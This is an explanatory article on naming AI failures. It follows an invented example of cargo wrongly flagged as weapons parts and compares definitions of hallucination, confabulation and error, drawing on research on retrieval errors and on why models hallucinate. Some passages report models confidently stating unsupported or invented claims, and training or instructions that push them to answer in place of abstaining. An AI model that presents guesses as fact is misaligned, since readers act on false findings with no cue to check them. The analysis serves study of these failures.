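# Hallucination or error: naming AI failures and assessing their risk

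## How an AI system comes to give a wrong answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sort items, summarise documents and answer questions, and some of what they produce is false. People call these false outputs hallucinations, errors, mistakes, misidentifications or fabrications, and a newspaper and an engineer may well use different words for the same event. The choice matters because readers infer a cause from the word, and the remedy depends on the cause. Retraining a model will not correct a shipping document that was wrong before the model received it. False outputs can have serious consequences. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes how a false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo set off US military planning that spring.

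"Error" is the broadest of these terms and covers any output that is wrong by a stated standard, whatever the cause. "Hallucination" is narrower and roughly means a false or unsupported statement that a text-writing system presents as fact, though researchers have several competing definitions.

An invented example illustrates the differences. A ship's manifest (the list of what it carries) has a line reading "industrial pumps, 40 crates". The crates do hold ordinary water pumps, on their way to a city waterworks, but an AI system that screens shipping papers reports them as parts for a weapons programme. The scores given for this example below are also invented.

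That output is an error if the standard is what is in the crates. The standard needs stating because there is more than one. If a smuggler had declared crates of weapons parts as "industrial pumps", a system that repeated the description word for word would match the paperwork but misidentify the cargo.

### Classifiers and language models

A classifier picks from a fixed list of categories, giving an item a score for each. For the pump line it might return 0.11 for ordinary cargo, 0.06 for dangerous goods and 0.83 for weapons-related goods. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.80, and any line with a weapons score above it goes to an inspector. Because the classifier outputs only categories and scores, it cannot make up a buyer or a delivery date. It also has no category for anything its builders failed to list, so it puts an unusual item in the closest available category.

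Putting the pumps in the weapons category is a misclassification. In everyday speech it is a misidentification, a word people also use when a language model or a human analyst mistakes one thing for another. It is also a false positive, meaning a flag on an item that lacks the property the system is looking for. The opposite failure is a false negative, such as a real shipment of weapons parts that the system doesn't flag. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives but increase false negatives. If the operator raises it to 0.90, the system no longer flags the pumps, but it also misses a real weapons shipment that scores 0.85.

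Shipping companies already use software for this sort of job. The Maritime Executive's *World Shipping Council Launches Cargo Safety Program to Prevent Fires* describes a tool that scans millions of cargo bookings, partly with AI, for keywords, trade patterns and other signs of undeclared dangerous goods. Carriers review the alerts and inspect the cargo where needed, so an alert alone does not establish that a shipment contains such goods.

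The figure of 0.83 is the classifier's confidence. It can be read as an 83% chance that the crates hold weapons parts only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 83 of every hundred lines that score about 0.83 turn out to be weapons-related. Calibration is not guaranteed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large AI models, notes that cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that training tries to reduce, tends to produce overconfident models.

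A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to give a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This basic procedure doesn't include checking the text against the facts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards institute, traces false output to this design, because the model approximates the statistical pattern of its training data and a likely continuation may be true or false.

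A language model has a probability for each token, but the reader usually has to judge its confidence from wording alone, such as "may be", "almost certainly" or a flat statement. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this expressed certainty from whether a claim is true and from whether the model's probabilities are calibrated. A model can write "the crates contain weapons parts" in the same tone it would use to name the capital of France.

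The two kinds of system overlap. As Yang and colleagues point out, some language models exist mainly to classify text, and an operator can also ask a chat model to answer only "ordinary" or "weapons-related". That answer is a classification, so the terms for classifiers apply to it. A person assessing a failure should therefore ask what task the system was doing, because knowing that it was a language model is not enough.

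### Answering from documents

A language model on its own has no information about a particular ship. Developers therefore often connect it to a collection of documents, which they call retrieval-augmented generation. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a typical version in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Software first cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the system turns it into numbers too and fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest. Another model ranks those chunks by relevance, and the top few go to the language model, which writes the answer.

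When documents are attached, a user can ask for grounding, which means tying each statement to a source that someone can check. The manifest line supports the statement "The ship carries 40 crates" but not "The crates hold parts for a weapons programme." If someone asks what the pumps are for and the documents do not contain the answer, the right response is abstention, which means declining to answer or writing that the documents do not give the end use.

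Models often answer when they lack the information to do so. In one test case from Leung and colleagues, a system was asked which stock exchange a company traded on. The documents did not contain the answer, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange". Training is partly the cause. Yang and colleagues observe that the examples usually used to teach models to follow instructions implicitly teach them to answer every question, including those beyond their knowledge.

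Leung's group asked their system 3,108 English questions about financial, legal and medical documents and got 832 wrong answers. They used a program to sort each wrong answer into one of 16 types, according to the stage that caused it. The results give some idea of how often each stage goes wrong in one untuned system.

### Following the pump line

An input error is a wrong output that comes from data that was already wrong or outdated before the AI system used it. Suppose a firm that supplies a weapons programme ordered the pumps, the sale fell through, and the waterworks bought them, but nobody corrected the buyer's name on the manifest. If a system matches that name against a watch list and reports a weapons link, its output is wrong even though it worked as its builders intended.

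Cargo papers are unreliable enough that an investigator has to consider whether they were wrong. *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies* (Schuler, 2026) reports that authorities in seven countries inspected 93,079 cargo units in 2025 and found deficiencies in 9,645 (10.36%). That figure includes bad packing as well as incorrect documents and labels, and it covers only the units that those authorities inspected and reported, so it is not an error rate for manifests in general.

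Researchers disagree on how to classify an error that comes from a faulty source document. Leung and colleagues leave such faults out of their scheme. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of systems that search in several steps, counts outdated evidence and wrong facts in otherwise relevant documents as retrieval failures. An error caused by an outdated manifest would therefore be missing from statistics based on the first scheme but count as a failure of the search component under the second.

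Even if the manifest is correct, the search may bring back the wrong document, such as the manifest of a ship with a similar name that really did carry weapons parts. The language model then summarises that document accurately, but the answer is still false. In Leung and colleagues' count, the most common type of error was missed retrieval, where the relevant chunk never reaches the model. It accounted for 229 of the 832 wrong answers. Another 207 came from bad cuts between chunks. In one case, the search missed a passage explaining why typhoons are frequent because the passage called the Philippines "the country". A manifest could have the same problem if the heading "unloaded at previous port" landed in one chunk and the cargo beneath it in another.

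Retrieving more documents does not always improve the answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that wider searches found the right passage more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell. A system can also find the right passage but drop it before the model sees it, because the model's input can hold only a limited amount of text.

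A system can find the right page and still misread it. Many shipping papers are scans or tables, which software has to convert into a form a model can process. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) treats this encoding step as a separate place for failure, since a system may receive the page as extracted text, as an image or as both. If the extraction shifts one column down by a row, the pumps are listed with the goods code of the item above them, and the system can reason correctly from that code and still give a wrong answer.

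A model may also misread text that arrived intact. Misinterpretation accounted for 178 of Leung and colleagues' wrong answers. In one, the system was asked for the sentences of two defendants and gave one man's prison term and the other's right to appeal. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which examined 200 errors from a different system, found that 31.0% arose after the correct evidence had reached the model, nearly as many as the 32.5% that came from retrieval. A common error of this kind was choosing the wrong name from several in the evidence. A model making this error could pair the pumps with the buyer of the next item on the list.

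In an unsupported inference, a model reads its source correctly but draws a conclusion the source doesn't support. For example, some industrial pumps have military uses. A model that correctly reads the entry for such a pump, and perhaps sees a port of call that looks suspicious, can move from "could serve a weapons programme" to "is for a weapons programme" without any document that supports the second claim. A model can also make this error when information is missing. When Leung and colleagues asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the retrieved text covered that year but did not mention fundraising, and the system answered that the company had raised nothing.

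Invention goes further, because the model adds a detail that appears nowhere. The report on the pumps might name a weapons institute as the final customer when no document mentions one. Leung and colleagues describe a patient whose hospital record showed general good health before the present illness. The system invented a history of Parkinson's disease for this patient, including symptoms. Most people mean something close to this by "hallucination", but the program labelled only 34 of the 832 wrong answers as mainly fabrication.

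The figure of 34 is only a rough indication, because the program's choice of error type matched the human annotators' choice just 40.3% of the time. The count also depends on the rest of the system. After the researchers improved the chunking and the search, wrong answers fell to 534, but the number labelled as fabrication rose to 53. Fabrication went from about 4% of the errors to about 10%.

A defensible sentence can also become wrong when a model rewrites it. Suppose a draft reads "pumps of this type may be suitable for a weapons programme", and a language model asked to shorten it for a busy commander writes "parts for a weapons programme". Belem and colleagues measured how often this happens by having five language models rewrite scientific findings and radiology reports. Another model, not told which text was the original, judged which version in each pair sounded more certain. Most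 of the five raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific findings, most of the change came with the first rewrite. Instructions to preserve the meaning and level of certainty reduced the share of news-style rewrites with altered certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%. None of these texts were intelligence reports or shipping papers, but those often pass through several summaries, and people also drop hedges.

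The analyst who signs off the report is the last person who can stop the falsehood. Opening the manifest would show the analyst that it says "pumps" and that the report's mention of weapons needs explaining. If the analyst approves the draft without checking, the false claim becomes an official finding. NIST lists automation bias (undue trust in automated output) and over-reliance among the risks of generative AI, and warns that users may act on false content because the system presents it confidently.

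### Why the wording does not reveal the cause

Each of these routes can produce the same sentence, "The ship is carrying parts for a weapons programme." The cause could be an outdated buyer's name, a shifted column, an invented customer or a summary that dropped the word "may". A reader who calls it a hallucination from the sentence alone is guessing at the cause. Even an oddly specific detail is weak evidence of invention, since it may come from the wrong ship's manifest.

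Several causes can also combine in one wrong answer. The system may retrieve an old manifest, draw too strong a conclusion from it and then leave out the remaining doubt when it writes a summary. Leung and colleagues asked their human annotators to name the earliest stage that had gone wrong, which is reasonable but only a convention. *When Failures Propagate* sets a stricter task, in which a diagnosis must name both the kind of failure and the search step where it began, using a full trace of the queries, the retrieved evidence and the answer.

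Finding the stage that caused an error is hard even with such records. The program that Leung and colleagues wrote could use the question, the correct answer and the chunks at each step, and it had only four stages to choose from. It agreed with the human annotators on 57.8% of the 377 wrong answers they had confirmed. The annotators traced 161 of those answers to retrieval, but the program attributed 40 of the 161 to the language model. Someone who has only the finished sentence about the pumps has none of that material.

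## Choosing a definition of hallucination

Most definitions of hallucination are based on comparing a sentence with a standard, such as a document or the facts, and not on how the sentence came about. Because the standard varies, the same sentence about the pumps can be a hallucination to one researcher and a correct answer to another. Researchers disagree partly because several fields borrowed the word for different purposes.

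### From fingerprints to chatbots

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an outside stimulus, such as a voice in an empty room. In computing, some early users of the word used it for something they wanted. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, set out to build a neural network that removes noise, such as the holes that sweat pores leave in the ridges, from fingerprint images. The network would first learn to turn random input into clean, fingerprint-like stripes, a stage Mjolsness called "hallucination". It would then have to produce stripes that matched a real print.

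Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, used the word similarly, for enlarging tiny faces in surveillance footage. Their algorithm found similar-looking areas in a training set of face photographs and used them to predict the missing detail. It could turn a few images of 12 by 16 pixels into one of 96 by 128, with eyebrows and lips for which the input held little evidence. They wrote that the added pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". The method depended on knowing that the picture showed a face. On a set of mostly outdoor scenes, the algorithm did worse than a standard enlargement method.

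Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, credit Baker and Kanade with the first use of the word in computer vision, but it appears in the fingerprint thesis about fifteen years earlier. They also note that the word later took on a negative meaning, as vision researchers began using it for objects that a captioning or detection system reports but that are not in the picture.

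*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of "hallucination" for systems that write text to a 2019 study of machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summaries then adopted the word. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) called a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document. For that study, trained annotators compared 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries each, four by different AI systems and one by a journalist. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the AI summaries.

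Under this standard, anything a summary added to the article was a hallucination, even if it was true. One article in the study described a politician's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. The journalist's own summary correctly gave it as 2016, and Maynez and colleagues labelled that year a hallucination. They called true additions "factual hallucinations" and argued that a summariser may include them if they improve the summary.

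Chatbots changed the usage again, because people often ask them questions without supplying any document. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reports that researchers working on large language models were by then using the word only for statements that are not factual or that nobody can verify. Most chatbot users now use it even more loosely, for almost any falsehood a chatbot produces.

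### Comparing the sentence with a source

The older definition is still used alongside the newer ones. Ji and colleagues define hallucination as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" and divide it into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, such as a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article dates it to 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a line about Chinese vaccine trials when the article never mentions them.

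Papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently. For Maynez and colleagues, a hallucination is intrinsic if the model misused material from the document, whether or not the result contradicts it. Their examples include a summary that called the politician a "former London mayoral candidate". The article contained the pieces of that phrase but did not confirm the claim. Under the definition from Ji and colleagues, the same phrase would be extrinsic because the article doesn't contradict it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or outside reality. Anyone who reports a count of "extrinsic hallucinations" therefore needs to say whose definition they are using.

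The advantage of defining hallucination by comparing a sentence with a source is that a checker needs only the source. But this definition ignores false statements that the model copied faithfully from a bad document, and it counts true statements as hallucinations if the document does not contain them. How much these true additions matter depends on the task. Ji and colleagues report that researchers tolerate very little unfaithfulness in summaries but more in open conversation, where engaging the user is also a goal. True additions may also be rare. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their summaries were wrong, although the systems they tested are old and newer models have far more background knowledge.

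### Facts, training data and confidence

Under a definition based on facts, a statement is a hallucination if it is false, whether or not it matches the document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a common version, "plausible yet nonfactual content". This is close to what most people expect the word to mean. It excludes the correct "2016" but includes a false cargo description that the model copied from a false manifest, so an input error counts as a hallucination even though the model did what its user asked. Applying the definition also requires someone to know the facts, which may be in dispute for a ship at sea.

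Some researchers keep both standards and give each its own name. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a scheme that separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the supplied context, or contain faulty logic. Separate names prevent some confusion, though a single sentence can belong to both groups.

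Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and a special case of error, but they mention a common alternative, which defines a hallucination as output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. If everything in the training data were true, every false statement would be a hallucination under this definition too, because it could have no such grounding. But real training data contain mistakes and outdated information. A model that repeats an outdated article about a ship's owner is not hallucinating in this sense, because the article supports its claim. The definition usefully distinguishes repeating a falsehood from producing a new one, but outsiders can rarely apply it because, as NIST points out, most developers do not disclose the specific sources of their training data.

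Some definitions also require confidence. Yang and colleagues describe hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count an incorrect answer as a hallucination only if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, which excludes both "I don't know" and "I am not sure, but maybe". They argue that today's models write fluently nearly all the time, so requiring an error to sound plausible excludes almost nothing. They also consider a firmly worded error more dangerous, because the reader gets no cue to check it. Only 35% of the papers they audited define hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

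"Confidence" here means the certainty of the wording, not the model's internal probabilities. That makes the condition easy to check, but the label "hallucination" then depends on a word or two. Changing "The pumps are for a weapons programme" to "The pumps may be for a weapons programme" would remove the label, although a commander in a hurry might react to both in the same way.

### A stated reference world

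Liu and colleagues argue that all these definitions have the same structure and differ only in what they take as true. In their opening example, a model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

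They propose that the evaluator write down the standard before calling anything a hallucination. The evaluator first specifies a reference world, W, which determines what is true for the task. It could be a document, a database, a web page, or the rules and current position of a chess game. Formally, W consists of the possible states of that world, the possible histories of the interaction, and rules for which combinations are allowed. The evaluator also states which part of W the model could see (the view, V) and which source takes precedence when sources disagree (the conflict policy, P).

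The evaluator then breaks the output y into separate claims, C(y), and marks each claim true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is marked false, that is, if T(x, c) = false for some claim c in C(y). Here x is the input and T is the function that assigns the marks under W and P.

For the pumps, W could be the manifest, with a policy that the manifest overrides everything else. W could also be the real contents and destination of the crates, with a policy that an inspection overrides the paperwork. If the manifest is accurate, "The crates hold rifles" is false under both choices of W. If a smuggler wrote the manifest, the sentence may be false under the first choice and true under the second.

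The "unknown" mark makes this definition narrower than it first appears. In another of their examples, a model receives a document saying that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. Liu and colleagues mark the capital false but the population unknown, because no document confirms or contradicts it. The model invented the population figure, and Maynez and colleagues would have counted it as an extrinsic hallucination. Under the newer definition it doesn't count, and the answer qualifies as a hallucination only because of its other claims.

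An evaluator can close this gap by adding a rule that the reference is complete, so anything missing from it is false. Liu and colleagues apply such a rule to the news article in their summarization example. The rule makes less sense for a manifest, since a cargo list is not supposed to explain what each item is for.

"X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and Liu and colleagues exclude the second, hedged one from their definition because it is vaguer. They would include "X is 70% likely" because they regard it as falsifiable. That is doubtful for a single shipment, since opening the crates would show what is in them but not whether 70% had been the right estimate.

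#### Planning errors and reward errors

Liu and colleagues also want people to stop using "hallucination" for everything that goes wrong with an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text. They reserve the term for an inaccurate picture of the world that shows up in the output. For example, a user tells an agent to press "Submit" on a payment form. The form has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but the agent reports that it will click "Submit" and tries to. They count this as a hallucination because the agent assumed a button that does not exist.

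A planning error is a bad choice made despite a correct understanding of the situation. An agent makes one when it correctly lists both buttons and then presses "Cancel" to make the payment. In the shipping case, a system might correctly record that a ship is carrying ordinary pumps to a waterworks, but still send the inspectors there before a ship with a suspicious cargo.

In an "incentive or reward error", the model has internal signs of uncertainty, but its training or instructions push it towards a confident answer anyway. Suppose a model's probabilities favour "pumps, purpose unknown", but its operator has told it always to name an end use, so it writes "weapons programme". On this account, the fault is in the operator's instruction.

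Separating world, planning and reward errors is useful for choosing a repair, but the formal test cannot distinguish them. It checks only whether the output contains a false claim, and "weapons programme" is false whether the model's internal picture was wrong or its operator demanded an answer. Liu and colleagues allow that a model with an excellent internal picture could "still hallucinate by making overconfident statements under partial information", which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the definition covers only errors in the picture itself. A user can apply the formal test to the sentence and treat the type of error as a guess about the cause that needs separate evidence.

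Researchers who see hallucination mainly as misplaced confidence would object that the model's internal picture is irrelevant, because a model that admits uncertainty misleads nobody. Liu and colleagues answer with a variation on the payment form. An agent whose picture of the page leaves out a real "Submit" button could honestly report that it doesn't know how to proceed. It would make no false claim, and the payment would still not go through. This is a fair point about whether the task succeeds, but for a reader deciding whether to believe an intelligence report, an honest "unknown" is much better than a false finding.

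The scheme works best where the reference world is small and fully known. In chess, software can check every claim about a position against the board and the rules, so researchers can produce thousands of labelled examples without human judges. Open questions about the real world have no complete reference. Liu and colleagues accept this and suggest using a limited reference from a fixed date, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. They also accept that splitting text into claims involves judgement, and that people may disagree about which source to trust when sources conflict.

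### Seven statements about one shipment

The table below applies the definitions to a model that must describe a shipment given the manifest line "industrial pumps, 40 crates". Unless the first column gives other circumstances, the crates hold water pumps for a city waterworks and the training data contain nothing about the ship. The columns headed "false" and "confidently false" use the real situation as the standard. The last two columns apply the definition from Liu and colleagues with different reference worlds.

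| Output and circumstances | Unfaithful to the manifest | False | No support in training data or prompt | Confidently false | Reference world is the manifest | Reference world is the real ship and cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The crates hold rifles." | Yes, intrinsic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The pumps are for a weapons programme." | Yes, extrinsic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unknown | Yes |
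| "The pumps are for a city waterworks." A guess that happens to be true. | Yes, extrinsic | No | Yes | No | No, unknown | No |
| "The crates hold industrial pumps." A smuggler wrote the manifest, and they hold rifles. | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The crates hold rifles." A smuggler wrote the manifest, and they do. | Yes, intrinsic | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "The pumps may be for a weapons programme." | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
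| "An arms firm owns the ship." False now, but the training data include an old article saying so. | Yes, extrinsic | Yes | No | Yes | No, unknown | Yes |

Only the first row is a hallucination under every definition. The sentence about rifles appears in two rows. The model has the same input and writes the same words in both, but in the smuggler's case the answer differs in half of the columns. Someone who has not seen inside the crates cannot tell which of the two rows applies.

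The two rows with a false manifest are the most awkward. A model that faithfully reports "industrial pumps" has summarised the manifest correctly, and calling the result a hallucination would send engineers to look for a fault in the model when the fault is in the paperwork. A model that writes "rifles" without any evidence has summarised badly but happens to be right. A definition based on facts would count the faithful summary as a hallucination but not the lucky guess, while one based on comparison with the manifest would do the opposite.

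How to classify the row with "may" is arguable under the first three definitions, because people who use them rarely decide whether a hint counts as a claim. One could say that the manifest gives no support for mentioning weapons at all, or that "may" makes no definite claim and a pump whose purpose is unknown may be for anything. An evaluator should decide this before counting, because otherwise two people can report different rates for the same outputs.

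### The case for another word

Some critics would rather drop the word "hallucination" than define it. One objection is that it describes a machine as if it had a mind. In a footnote to its guide, NIST reports commenters' concern that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both attribute human characteristics to AI systems, and it treats doing so as a risk in itself. Another objection is that the comparison is wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire about how reliable users find language models, recounts a 2024 philosophical argument that such a model is indifferent to truth rather than misperceiving anything.

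That argument leads some writers to prefer the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar must keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) summarises the dispute and reports Gunkel and Coghlan's reply that "bullshit" is just as human a metaphor as the one it would replace. They do not object to metaphors, but they find "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt.

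"Bullshit" is also unhelpful for classifying failures. If a model is indifferent to truth, it is equally indifferent when its answer is right, so the word applies to every output. It may fairly describe how language models work, but it would be useless in an incident log because it doesn't distinguish bad outputs from good ones.

"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it means a false account that a patient produces to fill a gap in memory, without intending to deceive. Unlike "hallucination", it doesn't suggest that the model perceives something. NIST adopted it as the formal name for one of the twelve risks in its guide to generative AI. NIST's short definition is the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The guide also applies the term to outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, or that contradict what the system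 wrote earlier in the same context. A generated report that gives the number of crates as 40 on its first page and 60 on its third would qualify, even if nobody knew the right number.

NIST has therefore combined several of the rival definitions. Its term clearly covers five of the seven rows in the table, including both rows with a false manifest, because the faithful report of "industrial pumps" is confidently stated and false, and the lucky report of "rifles" diverges from the input. The hedged sentence does not fit the short definition, but the longer passage doesn't make clear whether a divergence must also be confident, so that row is debatable here too.

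Other researchers use "confabulation" differently, so replacing "hallucination" with it has not solved the problem of inconsistent definitions. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of scientific errors, uses it for fluent, plausible text that contains subtle inaccuracies, such as a passage with "your RNA" where "your DNA" belongs. Kim and colleagues limit it to errors that persist under every rewording of the question they try, because they take the medical term to imply missing or inaccessible knowledge. An error that disappears under some equivalent wording is not a confabulation by their definition, though it can be one by NIST's.

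"Fabrication" has some support among researchers. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 40.46% preferred it. The term fits an invented customer or court case well, but it fits a misread column poorly because the model made nothing up. In ordinary English, it also suggests intent to deceive.

The simplest proposal is to call these outputs errors. *Hallucinating with AI* reports that some writers prefer this term because they think "hallucination" makes a failure sound like an amusing quirk. "Error" implies nothing about minds or causes, but it also covers spelling mistakes and a classifier's false positives, so anyone studying false statements from language models still needs a more specific term.

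Liu and colleagues keep the term "hallucination" mainly because they think it is too well established for a ban to work. They see the problem as too many definitions, each covering only part of the subject. Kim and colleagues keep it as a general term and use more exact names for the types within it. Ji and colleagues defend the metaphor itself, because a person having a hallucination finds it hard to tell from a real perception, just as a reader finds hallucinated text hard to tell from sound text. The comparison fits the reader's experience, even if it doesn't explain anything about the model.

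On balance, the case for keeping the word is stronger, provided that the person using it says what standard the output is judged against. "The report contains a hallucination" could describe seven different situations. Anyone with the manifest can check the slightly longer statement "The report contains a claim about weapons that the manifest does not support."

### Which definition suits which user

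Most of a reporter's readers will take "hallucination" to mean that the AI system stated something untrue, so the definition based on facts is closest to what they will understand. But to use it, the reporter has to establish what was true, which may be impossible the same day. When the reporter has the documents but no independent account of the cargo, comparison with a source is better, because it supports a precise statement that doesn't depend on what an inspection later finds. The strict condition about confidence also helps because it makes the reporter check the system's exact words, and an official's retelling may have left out a qualifier such as "may". Definitions that refer to training data are of little use to a reporter, who will almost never see the data.

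For an engineer, the most useful definition compares the output with a source. It separates the language model's performance from the quality of the documents, and the engineer can test it on thousands of examples without knowing the underlying facts. It doesn't count errors in the input as hallucinations, so the engineer will need to count those separately. The scheme from Liu and colleagues is worth the extra effort when a system draws on several sources that may disagree, such as a manifest, a port record and the model's own memory. Writing down which source takes precedence often reveals that nobody had decided. A team that trains its own models can also check whether the training data supports a false claim, because correcting a bad article takes different work from discouraging the model from making things up.

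A risk assessor cares about what happens when someone believes the output. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences, and confident falsehoods increase the severity because they give the reader no reason to pause. This favors the definition from Kim and colleagues, or the wider one from NIST, which also covers contradictions that someone could catch before acting. Under either definition, the assessor should count other errors as well as hallucinations. A later summary can drop the hedge from a hedged falsehood, which Kim and colleagues exclude, and a false manifest can send a boarding party to the wrong ship even if the model reports it faithfully.

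The assessor also has a reason to count unsupported guesses that turn out to be true, which fact-based definitions leave out. A system that names the right end use without evidence has shown that it will guess, and its next guess may be about a ship that someone is preparing to board.

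## Deciding whether hallucination is a separate kind of error

Agreeing on a definition of hallucination does not settle whether hallucinations arise differently from other errors. Kalai and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that they do not, because a language model produces falsehoods for the same statistical reasons that a classifier puts items in the wrong category. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument and added experiments.

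Half of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The result is called a base model. The other half is a proposed explanation of why hallucinations remain after the later training and testing that turn a base model into something people use.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

The mathematics starts with a set of plausible strings, or pieces of text, made up of valid strings, V, and errors, E. For birthdays, V contains each person's true date and the answer "I don't know", and E contains all the wrong dates. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, but the errors in real data should only make a model's output worse.

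A test could mix strings from both sets. Half come from the distribution that produced the training data, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. The task is to label each string "valid" or "error", which is ordinary binary classification.

Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every string. The rule is to label a string "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the results of this test limit how well the model can write:

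err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates a string from E.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid questions that the model gets wrong when it serves as the classifier.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid strings and errors. If the model is answering prompts, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.
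- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose a model has memorised half of the birthdays that people ask about. It classifies dates for that half perfectly. For the rest, it gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date "error". That is correct for the false dates but incorrect for the true ones, which make up half of the test questions about these birthdays. Over the whole test, err_iiv is therefore 0.25.

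Each birthday prompt has two valid answers (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. With an allowance of 0.01 for miscalibration, the model must get at least 2 × 0.25 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 48%, of the birthdays wrong. The true figure in this example is only slightly higher, at just under 50%.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is an error string that scores above the threshold. The model generates such a string with probability greater than 1/|E|, but the string appears in the test with probability only 1/(2|E|), so each mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The second is a valid string that scores below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the low-scoring strings about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid strings among them can account for very little of that probability,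 at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

The theorem allows for a language model that never produces falsehoods, such as one that always answers "I don't know". If the training data normally give dates, that model's δ is close to 1 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem applies to models that match the distribution of their training text, which pretraining pushes them to do. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the high-scoring strings by some factor would reduce cross-entropy, the measure that pretraining minimises.

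A small δ is compatible with the overconfidence that Yang and colleagues associate with cross-entropy. δ compares totals at a single threshold, so it can be small even when a model is overconfident about many individual strings.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and rarely misspells a word, but birthdays follow no pattern. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

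The paper derives a rule of thumb for facts like these. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule is based on Alan Turing's statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If an inspector opens 100 crates and 20 of them hold a product found in no other crate, the chance that the next crate holds a new product is about 20%.

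The number of facts that appear once in the training data therefore gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. Even a model that memorised every birthday it saw once would have to guess the ones it never saw, and in the proof those guesses produce the errors.

The 20% is also rounded. The full result subtracts 2/364, δ and a term for chance variation, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million.

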